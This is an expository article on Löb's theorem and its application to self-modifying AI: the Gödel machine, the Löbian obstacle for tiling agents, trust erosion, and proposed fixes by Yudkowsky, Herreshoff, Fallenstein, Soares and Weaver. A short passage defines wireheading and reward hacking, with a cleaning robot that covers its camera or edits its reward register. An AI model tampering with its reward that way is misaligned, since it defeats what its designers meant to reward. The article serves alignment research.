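# Löb's theorem, self-improving Bayesian AI and wireheading

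## Proof, self-reference and Löb's theorem, 1931 to 1955

Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, is a result in mathematical logic about statements of the form "if P is provable in this system, then P is true". It shows that a formal system of mathematics can prove such a statement only when it can already prove P. Artificial intelligence researchers took up the theorem decades later because a program that can rewrite its own code faces a similar question, whether it can trust its own reasoning enough to rewrite itself. Before it installs a new version of itself, it needs some reason to believe that the new version will reason well, and the new version will probably reason much as the old one does.

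### Turning proofs into numbers

A formal theory T consists of axioms and rules for deriving further sentences from them. It is formal because an algorithm can decide whether a sentence is an axiom and whether a step follows the rules. A proof in T is therefore a finite list of sentences that a machine can check line by line. T is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation, and sound if everything it proves is true. Every sound theory is consistent, but a consistent theory may still prove false sentences.

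The usual example is Peano arithmetic, or PA. Its axioms govern zero, the operation of adding one, addition, multiplication and induction, the principle that if 0 has some property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. PA has one induction axiom for each property its language can express. That makes infinitely many axioms, but recognising one is a routine mechanical task, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*. Somewhat weaker theories would be enough for most of what follows. The results also hold for stronger theories, including the set theory in which nearly all mathematics can be formalised.

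PA is a theory about numbers, but in 1931 Kurt Gödel showed how to express statements about sentences and proofs in it by coding them as numbers. Suppose the symbol "0" gets the number 1 and the symbol "=" gets the number 2. The sentence "0 = 0" is then the sequence 1, 2, 1, which can be packed into the single number 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90. Factorising 90 recovers the sentence. A proof is a sequence of sentences, so it can be coded as a number in the same way. The relation "n codes a proof in T of the sentence with code m" is then a relation between two numbers that a computer can check by calculation. PA is strong enough to express this relation and to prove or refute each particular case.

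The notation □φ stands for the arithmetical statement that some number codes a proof of φ in T, or in short that φ is provable in T. Despite how it looks, □φ contains only the numeral for φ's code, not φ itself. If φ has a proof, T can prove □φ, since this only requires checking that one proof, but proving that φ has no proof requires ruling out infinitely many candidates, which is often impossible in T.

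Gödel's other tool was self-reference. The diagonal lemma states that for any formula A(x) with one free variable there is a sentence D such that T proves "D ↔ A(code of D)". So whatever property of sentences the language can express, some sentence is provably equivalent to the claim that it has that property itself. This can look like sleight of hand, but the construction is short. Löb (1955), in *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin*, carried it out for the case that his theorem needs. Let sub(k, l) be the code of the expression that results when one takes the expression with code k and puts the numeral for l in place of its variable. Now consider this formula, in which a is the variable:

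"If the sentence with code sub(a, a) is provable, then φ."

The formula has a code, f. Substituting f for a gives the sentence "If the sentence with code sub(f, f) is provable, then φ." Since this sentence came from substituting f for the variable in the formula with code f, its own code is sub(f, f) by definition. The sentence is therefore about its own provability, and its construction uses only substitution and arithmetic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cautions against reading too much into such sentences, because the lemma guarantees that D and A(code of D) provably have the same truth value, not that they mean the same thing.

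The last ingredient is a set of three facts about □, the derivability conditions:

- P1. If T proves φ, then T proves □φ.
- P2. T proves □(φ → χ) → (□φ → □χ).
- P3. T proves □φ → □□φ.

P1 holds because a proof of φ is a finite object with a code, and T can verify by calculation that this number codes a proof of φ. P2 holds because joining a proof of φ → χ to a proof of φ and adding χ as the last line gives a proof of χ, and T can prove that this always works. P3 holds because the reasoning behind P1 can be carried out inside T. P3 takes by far the most work to establish. The textbook chapter *The Unprovability of Consistency* estimates that the proof would take about a dozen tedious pages and refers the reader elsewhere for it.

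P1 and P3 look alike, but P1 is a fact about T that we can establish from outside T, while P3 is a theorem of T. Much of the difficulty in this subject comes from confusing the two standpoints. The list does not include □φ → φ, "what is provable is so", which a reader might have expected to come first.

### Henkin's question and Löb's answer

Gödel had applied the diagonal lemma to unprovability, which gives a sentence G that is equivalent to "G is not provable in T". A consistent T cannot prove G. In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked whether a sentence that expresses its own provability is provable. The answer is not obvious, because the sentence is true if it is provable and false if it is not, and neither case leads to a contradiction.

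Georg Kreisel gave the first reply in 1953, arguing that the answer depends on how one expresses provability. *The Henkin Sentence* (Halbach and Visser, 2014) explains his examples using simpler versions that Henkin suggested. The first version replaces "x is provable" with "x equals q, or x is provable", where q is the code of the sentence obtained by putting q for x. That sentence is trivially provable, since q equals q. The second version uses "x differs from q, and x is provable", with q chosen in the same way, and the resulting sentence is refutable. In both versions, T proves the formula for a sentence's code exactly when T proves the sentence, which was all that Kreisel required. Henkin objected in a review that these formulas do not express provability in the intended sense, and that the question was still open for the standard formula.

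Löb closed it two years later. He set down conditions that any reasonable formula for provability ought to satisfy (five of them in the paper, though Halbach and Visser note that the three above are enough) and showed that under those conditions Henkin's sentence is always provable. His first draft proved only this. The referee saw that the argument gave something more general, and the referee, as Henkin later confirmed to Visser, was Henkin. The general result is Löb's theorem:

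If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

Henkin's sentence H is a special case. T proves H ↔ □H, so it proves □H → H, so it proves H.

The proof has the same structure as a paradox in ordinary language, which Löb added at the end of his paper on the referee's suggestion. Let A be any sentence, and let B be "If this sentence is true, then so is A." Suppose that B is true. Then its condition is met, so A is true. This shows that if B is true then A is true, which is B itself. So B is true, and therefore A is true. Since A could be any sentence, every sentence is true, which is absurd. The paradox does not arise in arithmetic because no formula of its language means "is true". There is a formula for "is provable", but with that formula the argument fails at the step from "A is provable" to "A". The hypothesis of Löb's theorem supplies this step for one particular sentence, which makes the argument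 a valid proof of that sentence.

Here is the proof in full. Assume that T proves □φ → φ. Each numbered formula below is a theorem of T.

1. ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ). The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence ψ that is equivalent to "if ψ is provable, then φ". It plays the part of B in the paradox.
2. □(ψ → (□ψ → φ)). The left-to-right half of line 1 is a theorem of T, so by P1 T also proves that it is provable.
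3. □ψ → □(□ψ → φ). P2 distributes the box: if ψ is provable, so is the conditional "if ψ is provable, then φ".
4. □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ). P2 distributes the box once more, over the inner conditional.
5. □ψ → □□ψ. This is P3: if ψ is provable, then it is provable that ψ is provable.
6. □ψ → □φ. Line 5 supplies the extra premise that line 4 asks for. A proof of ψ would therefore guarantee a proof of φ.
7. □φ → φ. This is the assumption, and the only place where the proof uses it.
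8. □ψ → φ. Chain lines 6 and 7 together.
9. ψ. Line 8 is the right-hand side of the equivalence in line 1, so the left-hand side follows.
10. □ψ. T has just proved ψ, so by P1 it proves that ψ is provable.
11. φ. Lines 8 and 10 give the conclusion.

The first six lines of the proof hold for any φ. Line 7 is the first to use the assumption that T proves □φ → φ. T also proves a formal version of the theorem about itself, □(□φ → φ) → □φ, so an agent that reasons in T can discover this limit on T without outside help.

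### Gödel's second theorem as a corollary

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows from Löb's theorem when φ is ⊥, a plain contradiction such as 0 = 1. T is consistent exactly if it does not prove ⊥, so the arithmetical statement of T's consistency is ¬□⊥. Suppose T proves ¬□⊥. In elementary logic "not X" is equivalent to "X implies a contradiction", so T also proves □⊥ → ⊥. This is the hypothesis of Löb's theorem, so T proves ⊥ and is inconsistent. Therefore, if a theory of this kind is consistent, it does not prove its own consistency.

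Gödel proved in 1931, by a different argument, that a consistent T cannot prove its own consistency. He had shown that a consistent T cannot prove G, and he observed that T can reproduce this reasoning and so prove "if T is consistent, then G is not provable". If T also proved its own consistency, it would prove that G is not provable. That statement is equivalent to G, so T would prove G, which a consistent T cannot do.

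Löb's theorem can also be derived from Gödel's second theorem, and some readers may find this direction more intuitive. Suppose again that T proves □φ → φ, and let T′ be T with ¬φ added as an axiom. Then T′ proves ¬□φ, the statement that T does not prove φ. This statement is equivalent to the consistency of T′, because adding ¬φ to T causes a contradiction exactly when T proves φ. So T′ proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, T′ must then be inconsistent, and therefore T proves φ.

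### What a theory can prove about its own soundness

Consistency is a modest thing to ask of a theory. Someone who relies on T wants it to be sound. The natural way to state soundness is a single sentence, "every sentence that T proves is true", but Alfred Tarski showed that no formula in the language of such a theory picks out the true sentences of that language. The nearest substitute is an infinite list of conditionals, one for each sentence φ:

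□φ → φ

This list is the soundness schema, also called a reflection principle. T proves □φ → φ whenever it proves φ, because a conditional follows from its second half. By Löb's theorem, these are the only items on the list that T proves.

PA proves 0 = 0, so it trivially proves "if PA proves 0 = 0, then 0 = 0". The corresponding conditional for 0 = 1 states in effect that PA is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, PA cannot prove this if it is consistent.

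The third is more instructive. A Goodstein sequence starts with a number written as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written in the same way. The first step replaces every 2 by a 3 and subtracts 1. The next rewrites the result in powers of 3, replaces every 3 by a 4 and subtracts 1 again, and so on. Starting from 3, the sequence runs 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, it climbs for an extremely long time. Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that every such sequence ends at 0, using methods that go beyond PA, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Kirby and Paris showed in 1982 that PA cannot prove it. The conditional "if PA proves Goodstein's theorem, then Goodstein's theorem holds" looks far weaker than the theorem, because it implies nothing about sequences unless there is a PA proof. The conditional is also true. Yet PA cannot prove it, because the eleven lines above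 would convert a PA proof of the conditional into a PA proof of Goodstein's theorem, which does not exist.

### Unprovable soundness and unreliability

Löb's theorem gives no reason to think that anything is wrong with PA. No consistent theory of this kind can prove its own soundness, but it does not follow that such a theory is unreliable. All three conditionals in the last section are true. PA cannot prove that all its theorems are true of the natural numbers, but they are, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* notes.

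The second incompleteness theorem only excludes a proof of T's consistency inside T, and other theories can supply one. Gerhard Gentzen proved the consistency of PA in 1936, using a form of induction stronger than PA's own. For many theories, mathematicians can establish consistency by an argument that they find conclusive. Such a proof may not reassure a sceptic about T, who may well doubt the stronger theory too.

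A theory's proof of its own consistency or inconsistency is poor evidence for what it proves. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including the one that states its own consistency, so *The Unprovability of Consistency* concludes that a theory's proof of its own consistency would provide no reason to believe it consistent. A consistent theory can also prove its own inconsistency. If PA is consistent, then adding the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" gives a theory that proves its own inconsistency but is still consistent. Otherwise PA would refute the axiom and so prove its own consistency, which it cannot do.

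In a 1951 lecture, Gödel observed that a person who sees that the axioms of T are correct sees with the same certainty that T is consistent, although this does not follow from those axioms. The person can add T's consistency as a new axiom, which gives a stronger theory that is as trustworthy as T but also cannot prove its own consistency. One can repeat this step without end, and no theory in the series proves its own soundness.

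Because of this limit, a reasoner that works in T cannot argue in general that whatever it proves in the future will be true, or that whatever another machine proves in T will be true. It can still assert φ once it has a proof of φ, because that step does not use the soundness schema. The limit would have little practical importance for an agent that only did mathematics, but it matters to an agent that must decide whether to hand its work over to another reasoner of the same kind. It is the source of what researchers call the Löbian obstacle.

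### The vocabulary of agents

A Bayesian agent holds its beliefs as probabilities and acts on them. It starts from a prior, a probability for each hypothesis before the evidence comes in. It updates by Bayes' rule, multiplying the probability of each hypothesis by how likely that hypothesis made the observed evidence, then rescaling so that the results add up to 1. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, and the agent picks the action with the highest expected utility, the average of those numbers weighted by probability. Suppose such an agent considers installing a new piece of its own code and gives a probability of 10% to the code being faulty. Good code is worth 10 units to it and faulty code is worth −100, so installing has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, and the agent declines. Then the code passes a test that good code always passes and faulty code passes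 half the time. The probability of a fault drops to about 5.3%, the expected utility rises to about 4.2, and the agent installs the code without needing a proof that it is good. Such reasoning does not entirely escape Löb's theorem, which has a probabilistic version. The usual theory also assumes that the agent already knows every logical consequence of what it believes.

Self-modification is any action by which an agent changes the program that will choose its later actions. The change may be as small as a new setting in a search procedure or as large as a complete replacement. A successor is either the modified agent or a separate agent that the first one builds to pursue its goal. The same term covers both because they raise the same problem of trust. Self-modification is unusual for decision theory because the agent has to evaluate its own future choices as well as the action's other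 effects on the world. Ordinarily it takes for granted that it will go on choosing sensibly.

Wireheading takes its name from experiments in which rats with an electrode in the brain pressed a lever to stimulate themselves. An artificial agent wireheads when it interferes with how its reward or utility is computed or observed, instead of bringing about what the reward was meant to encourage. For example, a cleaning robot that earns a point whenever its camera shows a clean floor could wirehead by taping a photograph of a clean floor over the lens, or by editing the register that stores its points. Sweeping the dust under a rug would be reward hacking but not wireheading. Reward hacking is the broader term for scoring well on a measure without doing what it was meant to reward.

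## From the Gödel machine to the Löbian obstacle, 2003 to 2013

In *Gödel Machines* (2003), Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist at the Swiss institute IDSIA, described an agent that would replace its own code only after proving that the replacement was better. His description was detailed enough for others to ask whether the agent would work. He took the idea of software that contains axioms about itself from Gödel's self-referential sentences.

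### The Gödel machine

A Gödel machine is an ordinary computer whose software has two main parts. The problem solver reads inputs from the world and chooses outputs. It can be any standard learning algorithm, even a poor one. The proof searcher runs alongside it and works from a list of axioms in the machine's memory. These axioms cover the hardware, the rewards and costs, whatever the designers know about the environment, the rules of probability, the utility function and the machine's initial program. One axiom might be that a counter in the processor goes up by one at each step unless a jump occurs, and another that the total reward rises by 3 whenever a certain input is "11". The program can include a description of itself without circularity, since a program can contain a routine that prints its own text.

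The utility function is usually the expected sum of all rewards from the present to the end of the machine's life. It takes into account the resources that computation uses, including the time spent searching for proofs.

The proof searcher generates pairs of a candidate program and an attempted proof. It searches for a proof of a "target theorem", Schmidhuber's term for the statement that handing control to the candidate at time t has higher utility than keeping the present software. When it finds one, the machine checks that time t has not yet passed and then runs the candidate. The candidate may overwrite any of the software, including the proof searcher and the axioms. It may also replace the utility function, but only if the change provably has higher utility under the old one.

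Schmidhuber claims that every such rewrite is "globally optimal", even though a machine that takes the first improvement it finds might be expected to miss a better one. He argues that the target theorem compares the candidate with everything the machine might do if it carried on, including finding better candidates later. Suppose that switching now has an expected utility of 80, but waiting has an expected utility of 90 because the searcher would probably find a much better program within the hour. Then the target theorem is false, and a machine with sound axioms will not prove it.

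The optimality is therefore relative to the axioms, utility function and proof searcher that the machine starts with. A far better program may exist that the searcher will never find. Schmidhuber also assumes that the axioms are consistent, but the argument generally needs them to be sound, since a consistent theory can still prove a false target theorem. An outside observer who believes the axioms can accept that they are sound, but Löb's theorem prevents the machine from proving this in general.

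Schmidhuber acknowledges that the machine must ignore any improvement it cannot prove useful, and that some environments and utility functions make every target theorem unprovable. He does not think this should worry us, because humans cannot do much with a rewrite either if no proof of its usefulness exists. This argument seems too quick, since people adopt many improvements on evidence well short of proof. So did Schmidhuber's own earlier success-story algorithm, which undid any self-modification that had not been followed by faster reward.

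### Whether it would ever rewrite itself

The optimality theorem describes the rewrites a Gödel machine would make, but it does not imply that the machine would make any. In some cases it clearly would. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the best policy is to press a lever repeatedly, but the machine's initial problem solver is stuck in a long set-up phase that earns no reward. A short proof shows that the machine would do better to abandon the set-up and start pressing. In such an environment, the machine might also delete its proof searcher, since searching for more proofs would only slow it down.

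He also suggests that it may be easy to prove that making part of the proof searcher twice as fast is worthwhile, because the change would take so little time. Others disagreed on this point. Around 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, asked on the SL4 mailing list how a machine could prove that its replacement's proofs were trustworthy. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, replied that it didn't need to, because the new prover is only supposed to find the same theorems faster. The machine therefore only has to prove that the new prover accepts exactly the theorems that the old one accepts.

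*AI reflection problem*, a 2011 discussion on the forum LessWrong, returned to this reply. One participant objected that the reply would let the machine copy its prover but not the rule of acting on what the prover proves. If the axioms are unsound, the old and new provers are unsound in the same way, and a proof that they agree gives no reason to think the new machine's actions will be good.

The same participant conceded that the target theorem avoids some of the difficulty, because it compares the new software with the old. An exact copy is as good as the original whether or not the axioms are sound. But a faster prover changes the machine's behaviour. Before the machine's life ends, it will find proofs that the slower prover would never have reached, and the machine will rewrite itself based on them. To prove that the extra speed is an advantage, the machine needs some reason to believe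 that those additional rewrites would be improvements. Oddly, the comparison also means that a Gödel machine might turn itself into an agent that it would not build as a separate machine.

Another participant thought it more useful to ask whether the machine would make even one rewrite. It would in the lever case, but in harder cases the participant could find no convincing argument that the proof search would ever end. The best strategy might be uncomputable, or the axioms might be too weak to prove that it is best, so Löb's theorem would be only one of several obstacles. This participant also proposed a simpler design, in which a fixed proof searcher rewrites only the problem solver. The searcher could still install a problem solver that modified itself, so the design might keep most of the benefit. But if the new problem solver also acted on proofs, the original difficulty would return,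 because the fixed searcher would have to establish that those proofs led to good actions.

The discussion did not settle the matter, and Schmidhuber's reply to a common question shows why it is hard. When asked what prevents later rewrites from being destructive, he answers that the machine makes the first rewrite only if it is provably useful given all the later rewrites it leads to. A single proof must therefore cover everything the machine's successors will do, including what they do on the basis of their own proofs.

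### The derivation

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff isolated the problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), using an agent much simpler than a Gödel machine. According to the draft's announcement, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, they refined the work with Mihaly Barasz and Paul Christiano at a November 2012 workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley. An agent tiles if the way it makes decisions leads it to approve building agents very similar to itself, with similar goals, so that the pattern can repeat.

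The agents in the paper have a goal G. An agent takes an action only if it has proved in T that the action will either achieve G or change nothing of importance. Suppose a parent agent runs a laboratory, and G is to produce a batch of medicine that meets a specification. The parent has 1,000 recipes to choose from and may run one only after proving that the recipe is safe, meaning that running it would achieve G or change nothing of importance.

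The parent can also build a successor that searches for recipes much faster, follows the same rule and reasons in the same T. Building the successor is itself an action, so the parent needs a proof that this is safe too. The natural argument runs as follows:

1. For every recipe b, if the successor runs b, then □(b is safe). The parent can prove this by reading the successor's code, which never starts a recipe without a valid proof.
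2. For every recipe b, □(b is safe) → b is safe. These statements belong to the soundness schema for T.
3. For every recipe b, if the successor runs b, then b is safe. This follows from lines 1 and 2.

If the successor runs no recipe, nothing important happens, so line 3 would complete the proof that building the successor is safe. The problem is line 2, because by Löb's theorem, T proves "□(b is safe) → b is safe" only if it also proves that b is safe. To establish line 2 for all 1,000 recipes, the parent would need to prove that all 1,000 are safe, including recipes for poison that the successor would never run. If only 3 of the recipes are safe and T is sound, 997 of those proofs do not exist.

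This is the Löbian obstacle. Someone outside the system who believes T is sound can accept line 2 and conclude that the successor deserves the same trust as the parent. The parent cannot reach this conclusion in T, even though it relies on T for every recipe it runs.

A theory cannot consistently include line 2 among its own axioms. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) points out that the diagonal lemma lets one write down a theory whose axioms include its own soundness schema. But Löb's theorem then applies to every sentence, so the theory proves everything. An agent that used it could prove that any recipe was safe, even a poisonous one.

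If T is consistent, the agent cannot approve any self-modification, so it rejects them all. This result follows from four assumptions. The parent accepts only proof, Löb's theorem applies to T, and the successor's theory is at least as strong as the parent's. The parent also doesn't know which actions the successor will take, so it has to rely on the general argument above. Under these assumptions, the parent rejects even a flawless successor or one identical to itself.

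The obstacle also arises without the strict goal. Fallenstein and Soares derived it for an agent that uses expected utility, as most theories of rational action do. Their agent has a default policy and a component called the suggester, which the agent's designers do not fully trust. The suggester proposes an action together with a proof that its expected utility is at least as high as that of the default. The agent checks the proof, takes the proposed action if the proof is valid, and otherwise follows the default. For example, if the default has an expected utility of 0.4 and the suggester proves that another action has an expected utility of 0.7, the agent takes the other action.

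Anyone who believes the theorems of T can see that this agent does at least as well as its default policy. Suppose the agent considers handing control to a successor of the same design, whose default policy is at least as good as its own. To approve this, it must prove in T that the successor will do at least as well as the successor's default. The successor departs from its default only when it has a proof, so the agent again has to infer that a statement is true from the fact that it is provable. Fallenstein and Soares show that the agent can justify the change if it can assume the soundness schema for the successor's theory. If both agents use ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, the agent can't assume this and the argument fails.

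The probabilities in this model describe the agent's uncertainty about its environment. They do not remove the Löbian obstacle, because the agent still needs a proof that one expected utility is at least as high as another. The same is true of Schmidhuber's design, whose axioms include probability theory. Fallenstein and Soares note that their agent becomes essentially a Gödel machine if by default it keeps using the same procedure for future choices, and that target theorems then become very difficult to prove. This supports the sceptics in the earlier discussion, but it does not show that a Gödel machine would never rewrite itself.

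### Why the parent cannot check every action in advance

Löb's theorem blocks the general argument, but the parent could try to do without that argument. It could work out that the successor will run recipe 417, prove that recipe 417 is safe, and then build the successor. The parent would not need the soundness schema for this proof, because it would never infer that a statement is true from the successor's ability to prove it.

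But a parent that can do this has already found the recipe, so it gains little from a successor that is better at finding recipes. The work also grows very quickly. Suppose the successor reads a sensor with ten possible values each day and chooses a recipe based on all its readings so far. Over ten days there are ten billion possible sequences of readings, and the parent would have to foresee what the successor would do in each of them. The parent could instead allow only recipes it has already proved safe. That would be a good safeguard, but the successor could then never use a recipe that the parent had not already checked.

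The Vingean principle requires that an agent be able to trust a successor whose particular actions it cannot predict. It is named after Vernor Vinge, a novelist and mathematician who argued that people cannot predict in detail what a mind more intelligent than their own will do. In *Vingean Reflection* (2015), Fallenstein and Soares ask how an agent can reason reliably about its future versions even if they are far more intelligent than it is. They treat this as part of the problem of keeping AI systems aligned with human interests when those systems improve themselves beyond human intelligence.

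Arbital's *Vingean reflection* illustrates the idea with Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers could not predict exactly how a game would go, but they understood how the program searched through possible moves, which gave them good reason to believe that it was trying to win and was good at it. Similarly, in the theory of tiling agents, the parent may refer to its successor's actions only inside quantifiers. It may use the statement "every recipe that the successor runs is safe" but not "the successor will run recipe 417".

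The Vingean principle is a condition for a solution to be useful, not a theorem. An agent can avoid the Löbian obstacle by violating the principle, but it could then never build a successor whose choices it cannot foresee, and self-improvement would lose most of its purpose.

### Ten generations of weaker theories

The parent can still follow the Vingean principle and require proof if it gives its successor a weaker theory, because a strong enough theory can prove the soundness schema for a weaker one.

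Let T₀ be PA plus whatever axioms describe the laboratory. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the soundness schema for T₀, in a form that also covers statements about all numbers: for every n, if T₀ proves φ(n), then φ(n). Let T₂ be T₁ plus the same schema for T₁, and continue up to T₁₀, which includes ten nested soundness assumptions.

A parent that reasons in T₁₀ can approve a successor that reasons in T₉. Line 2 of the argument is now "if T₉ proves that b is safe, then b is safe", and this follows from the axioms of T₁₀. The successor can approve an agent that reasons in T₈, which can approve one that reasons in T₇, and so on. The tenth successor reasons in T₀ and has no soundness assumptions left. It can run any recipe it proves safe, but it cannot use the argument to approve another agent that reasons in T₀. Fallenstein and Soares give the same construction starting from ZFC, in which an agent that begins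 with T₇ can rewrite itself seven times.

This is trust erosion, in which each successor must use a weaker theory than its parent. Successors lose ordinary mathematical theorems as well as the ability to approve further successors. PA can prove separately for each starting number that its Goodstein sequence ends at 0, but it cannot prove the general statement. T₁ can, because its additional axioms let it conclude that a statement is true of all numbers if T₀ proves it for each one. The ninth successor could therefore use Goodstein's theorem, but the tenth could not. If a recipe's safety depended on that theorem, the tenth successor would have to refuse it even though its parent could run it.

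Trust erosion, like paralysis, occurs only if the parent insists on proof and cannot foresee its successor's actions. Unlike paralysis, it also requires that the parent is willing to hand over to an agent with a weaker theory, and that its designers gave it some soundness assumptions to use up. Yudkowsky compared this supply of assumptions to a telomere, the end section of a chromosome, which gets shorter as cells divide.

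Starting with a very long telomere would delay the problem, but for how long depends on what counts as a rewrite. An agent that began with a million soundness assumptions and rewrote itself once a day would last for more than 2,700 years. But Fallenstein and Soares treat leaving the code unchanged as the same kind of choice as changing it, since either way the agent decides what will make its next decision. If an agent used up one assumption at each decision and made a thousand decisions per second, a million assumptions would last less than 17 minutes.

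Starting with infinitely many assumptions does not help either. A parent whose theory contained all of T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on could approve a successor at any finite level, but it would have to choose one, and only finitely many steps would remain from there. Logicians can continue the series beyond the finite levels by numbering the theories with ordinals, which extend the counting numbers into the infinite. But every descending sequence of ordinals is finite, so the chain of approved successors would still end.

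A more basic objection is that a person who accepts all eleven theories from T₀ to T₁₀ has no reason to trust the tenth successor's proofs less than the parent's. The successor becomes weaker only because the parent could not otherwise approve it.

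## Attempts to restore self-trust within logic, 2013 to 2025

Trust erosion would do little harm if agents never ran out of soundness assumptions. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 paper contains two constructions meant to achieve this. Both allow an endless line of agents in which each can approve the next and none has to fall below a fixed level of deductive strength.

### A descending sequence with no last theory

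The obvious attempt is an infinite sequence of theories D₀, D₁, D₂, ..., in which each Dₙ consists of PA plus the soundness schema for Dₙ₊₁. An agent that reasons in D₀ could approve a successor that reasons in D₁, which could approve one that reasons in D₂, and so on. The diagonal lemma lets one define such a sequence even though each theory refers to the next.

However, every theory Dₙ is inconsistent. Let φ be the statement "every Dₙ is inconsistent", and suppose that PA proves φ. Each Dₙ contains PA, so it proves that Dₙ₊₁ is inconsistent. But the extra axioms of Dₙ imply that Dₙ₊₁ is consistent, so Dₙ contradicts itself. This holds for every n, so φ is true. PA can carry out this reasoning, so it proves "if PA proves φ, then φ". By Löb's theorem, PA then proves φ.

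A workable sequence has to be less direct. Fallenstein and Soares describe one that Fallenstein published in 2013, in which every theory Dₙ is sound. Dₙ proves "if Dₙ₊₁ proves φ, then φ" only for statements φ of the form "for every number m, a certain calculation on m gives the answer yes". If the environment is computable, one such statement is "for every m, the AI does not destroy the world in the first m time steps".

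One can build such a sequence from a number that probably doesn't exist. Let K be the code of the first proof of a contradiction in ZFC. Few mathematicians expect there to be such a proof, but PA cannot rule it out. Take the theories T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on from the laboratory example, where each theory adds the soundness schema for the one before, and leave out the axioms about the laboratory so that T₀ is simply PA. Now let Dₙ be PA plus the assumption "if K exists, then T₍K₋ₙ₎ is sound", written out as a schema. Dₙ can justify relying on Dₙ₊₁ whether or not K exists:

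- If K exists, T₍K₋ₙ₎ already includes the soundness schema for the theory one level below it. It therefore proves everything that Dₙ₊₁ proves, and Dₙ assumes that T₍K₋ₙ₎ is sound.
- If K does not exist, ZFC is consistent. ZFC also proves everything that Dₙ₊₁ proves. Suppose one of these theorems had the form "for every m, the calculation gives yes" and was false. Then the calculation would give "no" for some particular m, ZFC could confirm this by doing the calculation, and ZFC would contradict itself. So the theorem is true.

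The restriction on φ comes from the second case, where the argument only works for statements that a single calculation could refute. Under this restriction, an agent can justify an indefinite series of rewrites. Fallenstein and Soares put expected utility into the required form by summing discounted utility over time steps, so the claim that one action is at least as good as another becomes a claim about every finite stretch of time.

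### An unspecified number of levels

The other construction, parametric polymorphism, uses the same theory for every generation. Programmers call code parametrically polymorphic if it works the same way for any type of data. Here, one argument works for any value of κ (kappa), the unspecified number of trust levels that remain.

The theory Tκ consists of PA, a constant κ whose value no axiom settles, and a weakened soundness schema:

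If κ > 0 and Tκ proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1).

These axioms are true for any value of κ. They are trivially true when κ is 0, so every theorem of Tκ is true when κ is 0. It follows that the axioms, and therefore the theorems, are true when κ is 1, and so on for every larger value. Tκ also avoids the problem posed by Löb's theorem, because when φ does not mention κ, Tκ proves "if φ is provable, then φ" only on the condition that κ is greater than 0, and it cannot prove this condition.

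Suppose the laboratory's agents may act only after proving in Tκ that the action will cause no accident for κ days, counting today. On Monday, a parent considers building a successor that will start work on Tuesday under the same rule. The successor will run a recipe only if Tκ proves that there will be no accident for κ days from Tuesday. From such a proof, the parent can infer only that there will be no accident for κ − 1 days from Tuesday. If building the successor causes no accident on Monday, there will be no accident for κ days from Monday, which is what the parent had to prove. It can therefore approve a successor with the same theory and the same rule.

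Since the theorem holds for every value of κ, an outside observer can conclude that there will never be an accident, but the parent can't draw this conclusion in Tκ. The designers also have to express the goal in terms of κ, which is easy when the goal is to avoid accidents but awkward when the agent must complete a task at some unspecified time.

### Weaver's assertible sentences

Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, called the two constructions clever but nonstandard in a way he thought was probably unavoidable. His own proposal begins with an easier problem, in which the parent builds an assistant that never runs a recipe and only searches for proofs in the parent's own theory. If the assistant reports that it has proved recipe 417 safe, the parent cannot simply rely on the report because of the Löbian obstacle. The parent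 has to check the proof line by line, even though it knows what the result will be.

Weaver points out that programming the parent to accept "A is provable" wherever it would accept A leaves other cases unsolved. The parent might prove "A, or A is provable", which ought to be good enough, without being able to prove either half. Or it might prove that A(n) is provable for every number n, but be unable to prove that A(n) holds for every n. No choice of theory T avoids this second case. Let A(n) be "n does not code a proof of a contradiction in T". For each n, either A(n) is true and T can prove it by calculation, or T is inconsistent and proves everything. This argument can be carried out in T, so T proves that every A(n) is provable. If T could also prove that A(n) holds for every n, it would prove its own consistency.

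Weaver therefore adds a new predicate to the theory. A sentence is assertible if there is a perfect rational justification for asserting it, whether or not that justification is a proof in some particular formal system. Write J(A) for "A is assertible". The main rules are:

- A → J(A), which Weaver calls capture.
- J(A → B) → (J(A) → J(B)), as for provability.
- If J(A(n)) holds for every n, then "A(n) holds for every n" is assertible.
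- If J(A) or J(B) holds, then "A or B" is assertible, and conversely.

Weaver's system omits two familiar principles. It has no axiom J(A) → A, because adopting it would mean accepting all justifications as valid, including any that used the axiom itself. It also uses intuitionistic logic, which does not assume that every sentence is either true or false, so we cannot assume that J(A) either holds or fails.

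These omissions prevent a version of the liar paradox. Let L be a sentence equivalent to "L is not assertible". If L holds, then L is not assertible, but by capture it is. So L is false. The argument stops there because the theory lacks the axiom J(L) → L. With that axiom, it would follow that L is not assertible, which is equivalent to L, and the theory would contradict itself.

The resulting theory can prove that all its own theorems are assertible. An additional axiom states that the other axioms are assertible, capture makes this axiom assertible too, and each step of a proof leads from assertible sentences to another assertible sentence. Weaver then changes the rule for acting so that whenever A licenses an action, J(A) does too. The assistant's report is now enough to justify acting, because "recipe 417 is safe" is provable and therefore assertible. "A, or A is provable" is also enough,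 since either half implies J(A), as is the statement that every A(n) is provable.

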